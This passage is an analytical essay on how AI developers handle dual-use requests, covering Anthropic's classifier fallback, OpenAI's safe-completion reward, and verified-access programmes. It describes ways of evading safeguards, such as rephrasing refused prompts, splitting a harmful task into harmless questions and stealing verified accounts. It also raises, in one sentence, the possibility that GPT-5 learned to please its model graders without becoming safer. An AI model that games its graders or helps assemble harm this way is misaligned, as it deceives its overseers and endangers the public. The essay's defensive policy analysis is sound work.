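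To manage false positives, the Qwen Team lets operators choose between a strict and a loose reading of Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label. Outsiders can compare the two readings using its published scores, although these combine false positives and misses. Anthropic instead makes the decision for all users of Fable 5. That is easier to justify when a miss would mainly harm people other than the operator, who might otherwise choose the looser setting for convenience.

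### Evidence about hostile users

Anthropic's case for blocking ambiguous dual-use biology requests rests partly on how adversaries behave. Anthropic writes that sophisticated adversaries "know how to exploit this ambiguity to obscure their intent". If so, they behave as the theory predicts, choosing plausible requests because those get through.

The announcement supports this by citing the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, which says that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. The assessment is evidence that capable adversaries exist, but it doesn't show that any of them has disguised a request to Claude as ordinary research, and the announcement describes no such case. Anthropic may have good reasons not to publish one, since an example could teach others what works.

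More public evidence exists on how much Mythos 5 could help. Anthropic gave six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, 16 hours to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Three of the pairs included a specialist in plant disease, and two of the other three pairs outperformed all of them. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. The exercise was small and produced only plans. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could probably speed up a well-resourced expert team working on a new biological weapon, but was too weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from serious mistakes to replace most world-class experts.

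Results for the newest version are similar. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an exercise in which 13 of 16 participants said that without Mythos 5.2, 16 hours wouldn't have been enough to complete a task about viruses that infect bacteria. But no report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

### The case for and against blocking

The main argument for blocking ambiguous requests is that wrongly allowing a harmful request can do far more damage than wrongly blocking a harmless one. A student who gets a weaker model's answer about giraffes loses very little, while help with a biological weapon could contribute to many deaths.

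Anthropic says that holding Fable 5 back until its classifiers were more precise would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, argues that for users, the realistic alternative to getting Opus about 5% of the time was getting it all the time. This is a good defence of launching with a wide safety margin, but a weaker defence of keeping it once the developer has had time to improve the classifier.

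The argument from catastrophe also needs care when applied to a single request, because making a weapon takes many steps and one missed request may give an adversary little. If a project needed 50 answers and the classifier independently missed one request in twenty, the chance that all 50 would get through at the first attempt would be negligible. Repeated attempts improve the adversary's chances, and a universal jailbreak removes this protection. A developer might therefore do more good by detecting persistent attempts and fixing universal jailbreaks than by blocking another thousand requests that are almost certainly harmless.

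The main argument against blocking is that it often most burdens people who could use the answers to protect others. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*, reports that Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, to identify 271 vulnerabilities that it fixed in one version of Firefox. In June, dozens of security experts and executives signed an open letter objecting to government restrictions that cut off access to the models entirely, warning that this could slow people who find flaws before attackers do. A fallback to a weaker model is less restrictive, and Mozilla had found 22 security-sensitive bugs with an older Opus model. But defenders who need to show that a flaw can be exploited lose the stronger model's help on the task where it has its largest advantage.

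Developers can reduce this burden by giving verified professionals access to the blocked abilities. The Context (2026) describes Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber as examples of this approach.

Blocking a task in Fable 5 mostly inconveniences honest users if determined adversaries can use a rival model for it, as with the vulnerabilities in the June report. Anthropic thinks that a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the model. It doesn't believe that such states currently prioritize this. Stealing a model is also far harder than typing a request, so the classifier still matters against everyone who can't steal one.

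This objection is strongest for finding software flaws, where several models had similar abilities by June. It is weaker for advanced biology, if Anthropic is right that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities available nowhere else. If a comparable model becomes available without similar safeguards, those capabilities will no longer be unique to Fable 5, and blocking the same research in Fable would need a new justification.

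## Partial answers and verified users

A developer that blocks dual-use requests, or falls back to a weaker model as Anthropic does, guesses the sender's purpose from the wording. Two other approaches rely less on that guess. A model can give everyone the part of an answer that is safe for anyone to have, or the developer can find out who is asking and give trusted users more.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

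OpenAI used to train its models either to answer a request in full or to refuse it, depending on how harmful the request seemed. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) uses two prompts to show how much the outcome depended on wording. Both ask for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic material from a distance, but one reads like an engineering exercise and the other states the aim more bluntly. OpenAI's model o3 answered the first in full and refused the second. An adversary who was refused would only have had to rephrase the question.

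For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to what it calls safe-completion training, which teaches the model to choose between three kinds of response:

- **A direct answer**, if the request is harmless.
- **A safe completion**, which gives general guidance but leaves out details that someone could act on.
- **A refusal with redirection**, which briefly explains why the model can't help and suggests safer alternatives.

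The training has two stages. In the first, a model receives requests together with OpenAI's safety rules for the topic, and writes out its reasoning and an answer. Another model discards the unsafe answers, and GPT-5 learns to produce the rest from the requests alone. In the second stage, GPT-5 answers more requests, and two other models score each answer from 0 to 1, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The reward is the product of the two scores:

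$$r = h \times s$$

An answer can earn a high helpfulness score *h* either by doing what the user asked or by offering good alternatives. The safety score *s* is 1 for an answer that follows the rules, 0 for a severe violation, and something in between for a slight one. These invented scores show how the reward works for a dual-use request:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
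| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General explanation | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| General explanation with a little too much detail | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

If the two scores were added, full instructions would earn 1.0, almost as much as a bare refusal. Multiplying them gives a severe violation no reward, however helpful it is. But the last row still earns more than the fully compliant answer above it, so the reward favors a slight violation when the extra detail is useful enough. The safety grader would have to score this violation below about 0.67 to prevent that.

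OpenAI also changed its rules on crime and other wrongdoing. The test used to be whether a user was seeking instructions, and is now whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, the model can now answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of well-known methods. It should still refuse even general information to someone who states an intention to do harm, but few adversaries who want an answer will state one.

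Borderline cases remain because someone still has to decide how much detail is too much. But that decision now depends on the content of an answer, which the developer can read in full, instead of the user's purpose, which the developer can't see.

### Tests of safe completions

Yuan and colleagues used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic and collected four answers to each prompt from every model. A grading model classified each prompt's intent from its wording alone and labelled the prompt dual-use if the intent was unclear. The dual-use group therefore roughly corresponds to the ambiguous region, as classified by a model.

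The researchers compared two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, which they trained to differ only in safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers. Those models differ in architecture, training data and general ability too, so only the first, controlled comparison isolates the effect of the new training.

| Measure | Controlled comparison | GPT-5 Thinking compared with o3 |
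|---|---|---|
| Safety on dual-use prompts (model graders) | Higher | 9 points higher |
| Safety on malicious prompts (model graders) | About the same | 10 points higher |
| Share of answers rated safe (human reviewers) | 90%, up from 87% | 90%, up from 85% |
| Which answer was more helpful (human reviewers) | New 53%, old 30%, rest tied | New 56%, old 32%, rest tied |

The controlled result supports the claim that safe completions make answers to dual-use prompts safer, but some of the 9 points may come from GPT-5's other advantages.

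A separate test used 620 prompts related to biological risk. Among the answers graders called unsafe, 14.7% of those from GPT-5 Thinking could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of those from o3. GPT-5 Thinking was also safer overall on these prompts, so its serious failures were rarer. The lower share alone wouldn't show this. If a model gives ten unsafe answers, four of them serious, and retraining adds ten mild ones, the serious share falls from 40% to 20% while the number of serious answers stays the same. In the controlled comparison, safety on the biology prompts didn't change, but helpfulness rose by about half a point on a four-point scale.

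Models did most of the grading. GPT-5's training had also rewarded answers that models scored highly under OpenAI's rules, so it may have learned to score well with such graders in ways that don't make its answers safer. The human reviewers provide a partial check. For each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, three to five reviewers compared a pair of answers without seeing OpenAI's rules, and their verdicts agreed in direction with the models' grades. But people without specialist knowledge may not recognise which technical details would help an attacker.

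The human comparison also corrects a flaw in the automated helpfulness scores, which count only safe answers. When o3 answered a dual-use prompt in full and the grader called the answer unsafe, one of o3's most detailed answers was left out of its average. The reviewers compared both safe and unsafe answers to the same prompts and still found the new models' answers more helpful.

### Harm assembled from harmless parts

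All these tests graded answers one at a time. Suppose a set of dangerous instructions consists of 20 details, each harmless alone. An adversary who asks about one detail at a time could receive 20 answers that each deserve a perfect safety score but together make up the instructions. Unlike the project in the previous section, which needed 50 answers to get past a classifier, this approach doesn't depend on luck, because every answer complies with the rules.

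Yuan and colleagues note that people already disguise harmful aims as coursework or security research, then steer a model from general discussion to specifics. Grading whole conversations would help, but not if the person starts a new conversation for each question or asks another company's model some of the questions.

Splitting a task into separate questions requires some skill. The adversary has to know which details matter, ask for them without revealing the aim, and notice when two answers don't fit together. A novice may not manage this, so partial answers offer more protection against novices than against a trained team. A second model without safeguards could supply some of the skill a novice lacks by planning the questions and combining the replies.

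Partial answers also hurt honest experts the most. OpenAI's rules restrict help such as step-by-step procedures and troubleshooting, which professionals often need. GPT-5 gave no figures in reply to the engineering version of the pyrotechnics prompt. It recommended safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered to draft a checklist for the supplier. That may be enough for a curious student, but a licensed technician probably has the manuals already. A virologist whose experiment keeps failing gets even less from an overview of virology. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers with beneficial aims.

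### What identity and history add

In the earlier example of 300 identical requests, 30 of them harmful, the operator's best choice was to block them all. Blocking the 270 honest senders, at a loss of 10 each, gave a total loss of 2,700, while letting the 30 harmful requests through, at a loss of 100 each, would have given 3,000.

Suppose the operator now learns that 200 of the requests come from verified professionals and only one of these is harmful. Of the other 100 requests, 29 are harmful. The operator can allow the first group, at a loss of 100 for the one miss, and block the second, at a loss of 710 for its 71 honest senders. The total loss falls from 2,700 to 810, although the classifier hasn't improved and the requests still look the same.

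An account's past requests add further evidence. Suppose one user in 1,000 is an attacker, and an account makes five requests that are each three times as common among attackers as among defenders. If the requests are otherwise independent, the odds that the account belongs to an attacker rise from about 1:1,000 to 243:1,000, a probability of almost 20%, even though none of the five requests would have justified a block alone.

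Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an espionage group, which Anthropic links to Russia, that used AI to check whether security products detected its malware and to rebuild any program they caught. A penetration tester may do the same with a client's permission. But the group also took over accounts, copied whole mailboxes, and targeted more than 20 organisations, including ministries and embassies. Many of these steps might look like legitimate testing on their own, but no legitimate test looks like the whole operation.

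A user's history is much less useful if an adversary can open a new account for every few requests. An identity check makes new accounts harder to open, so adversaries can't leave their history behind as easily. It can also help when someone assembles something harmful from individually harmless answers, as long as they ask the same company all the questions.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

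OpenAI launched this programme as a pilot in February 2026, together with GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code". The user could intend to fix the code or to attack it, and OpenAI says that restrictions meant to stop attackers have hindered good-faith work.

By May, OpenAI offered three levels of access, according to The Decoder. The public got a model with the standard restrictions, and verified defenders got GPT-5.5 with looser filters. A separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, had the fewest restrictions and was meant for authorised penetration testing. At that point, OpenAI gave it only to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure.

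Verified users face fewer refusals on approved tasks, but they must still follow OpenAI's usage policies. The programme doesn't allow them to steal data, create or deploy malware, or test systems destructively or without permission. OpenAI also runs classifiers that look for signs of suspicious activity. IT Brief New Zealand reports that users of the most permissive models face stricter verification and monitoring. Individuals must turn on extra account security, while organisations can attest that they use phishing-resistant logins.

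### Anthropic's verification programmes

Anthropic has exempted some users from its classifiers since at least May 2025. HLTH (2026) reports that selected biology researchers were among those with access to Mythos 5 when Anthropic released it in June 2026. In September, Anthropic said it had developed a biology access programme with the US government and expected to open enrolment to scientists soon.

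Anthropic now serves such users through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that are more permissive for biology but still in place. The programme matters most to professional biologists, whose work Fable 5 mostly blocked even after the August update.

Approval in one field doesn't carry over to another. A security firm approved under the sister scheme for cybersecurity is still subject to the ordinary biology safeguards. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the rules of that scheme, which show in detail what a developer can ask for in return for access. The scheme had one level until October 2026 and now has three.

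| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Work it allows | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a vulnerability is real | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
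| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Individuals show a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also provide their registration details, and those that want Red Team Access need evidence of their work, such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a vulnerability. They must confirm that they run background checks on staff. Anthropic and the US government together review every application for Specialized Access.

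Some requests stay off limits at every level, including any with a stated malicious purpose and those for extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. Anthropic warns that its classifiers may still block some permitted work.

Members normally have to let Anthropic retain their data so it can monitor for misuse, and people review what the automated systems flag. Organisations already exempt from data retention can keep that exemption for internal work, so Anthropic presumably learns less about what their staff do.

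### What adversaries target instead

If verified accounts can get answers that disguised requests can't, adversaries have a reason to steal those accounts. In the example with 300 requests, suppose that 20 of the 29 blocked adversaries obtain verified accounts. The verified group then sends 220 requests, of which 21, or 9.5%, are harmful. This is just above the threshold of about 9.1%, so the operator should go back to blocking everyone. Verification is therefore useful only if getting verified remains much harder for adversaries than for honest users.

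According to Anthropic's September report, criminals have already broken into companies and stolen their AI API keys, which are codes that let software use a model through the owner's account. They used one stolen key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. None of the cyber cases in the report involved Fable or Mythos, but a key to a verified account would be more valuable.

Members of the cybersecurity programme therefore have to replace their keys at least every seven days, which would have cut those three weeks to one at most. From 15 December 2026, even the lowest level of access will no longer allow long-lived keys. These rules don't help if the thief is still inside the company's systems and can take the next key too.

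An adversary can also apply for an account under false pretences. Software can now forge convincing documents, so Anthropic asks for evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry. It warns that a screenshot or a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

Genuine credentials can also mislead. Many companies pay outsiders bug bounties for reporting security flaws. One attacker in the September report claimed to have collected legitimate bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies they had also infiltrated and extorted. No document check would expose such a person, because the record of useful security work is real.

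The same problem arises in biology. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* describes five cases from the report in which researchers used Claude for advanced, possibly dual-use work and Anthropic banned their accounts. If the researchers were working scientists, proof of their profession would have made them look safer. These cases are some of the best public evidence that a risky biology request can come from someone with real expertise, though doing research that could support a weapon doesn't prove that anyone intended to build one.

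Insiders are harder still to detect, because they have passed every check. If one employee in 10,000 would misuse such access, a team of 75 has less than a 1% chance of including one, but 1,000 teams of that size would probably include seven or eight. Limits on team size reduce this risk, and a record of past requests may help the developer notice a change in behaviour. OpenAI's terms for biology research allow only work authorised by the customer's institution and described in the approved application. A project outside that description therefore stands out, even if it would look normal for another biologist.

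### Privacy

TechCrunch (2026) reports that Anthropic may verify a consumer's identity by collecting a scan of their passport or driving licence, a selfie, and a template of their facial geometry. Some US states, including Illinois, legally protect such templates as biometric data. If a template leaks, the person can't change their face the way they could change a leaked password.

Techzine adds that users may refuse, but that the consequences are unclear and could range from extra filters to a complete block. It suggests that identity checks are also meant to stop foreign competitors from copying Claude through shared accounts. Data a company collects to prevent weapons development could then also serve its commercial interests.

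The main reply is that few people need to take part. Ordinary users can review code and fix known flaws with the public models, and the revised privacy policy doesn't apply to business customers. This is less reassuring for independent researchers, who have to choose between handing over an ID and using a weaker model.

Retained requests are a different worry because they may describe an unfixed flaw or an unpublished drug. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep this data in cloud storage they control, which would protect trade secrets better but would not protect people's passport scans.

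### Independent and foreign researchers

Individuals can apply only for the lowest level of Anthropic's cybersecurity programme, which excludes exploit development. OpenAI's special access for life scientists is open only to select institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. A talented researcher without an employer may therefore be unable to get access, while a state could set up a front company with proper registration and certified staff. Like the stricter filters discussed earlier, these rules most burden the honest people who find it hardest to adapt.

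Foreign researchers have had an additional problem because Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organisations even after the US government lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models at the end of June, according to ERP Today's *life sciences AI*.

Access has widened since then. Anthropic now accepts CHECK, a British accreditation, as evidence from testing firms, which suggests that the programme isn't only for Americans. Firms without a well-known accreditation can qualify if they have been registered for a year, employ at least two certified testers and can show a recent report or client reference. Neowin notes that OpenAI opened an earlier security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to thousands of developers while Anthropic was limiting Mythos to a few companies.

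As a developer widens access, each new group of users is harder to check than the last. The developer could reduce the harm of excluding people by letting outsiders work under a verified sponsor. Anthropic allows something close to this for clients of security firms, who can receive finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed but can't prompt the model themselves. Universities could sponsor independent scientists in the same way, though they would then be responsible for people they don't employ.

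### Companies as gatekeepers

These programmes let a private company decide which scientists and security experts may use some of the most capable tools in their fields. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, but to the same company. A wrong decision can do more harm than a blocked question, since a penetration testing firm that loses access may also lose clients.

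In *Anthropic report*, the physician Gounder (2026) raises the opposite concern, pointing out that Anthropic acted voluntarily in the five biology cases and that no law provides equivalent guardrails. A company with this freedom to exclude people could also stop checking them, for instance if strict rules drive customers to a competitor.

One argument for company control is that the companies run the models, see the requests and can act within hours. Government control can also be cruder, as in June, when an order aimed at foreign nationals led Anthropic to suspend two models for everyone. Government involvement in individual decisions also has drawbacks. For example, a foreign power company that wants Specialized Access has to let the US government review plans to attack the company's own grid.

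An independent appeals body would address the worry about arbitrary exclusion. It could work like the European bodies that hear disputes about removed posts, though it would need access to confidential evidence about security and weapons. It wouldn't stop a company from relaxing its checks. That would require a legal minimum standard for every developer. Without one, competition lets adversaries, as well as honest researchers whom one company has wrongly rejected, try another company.
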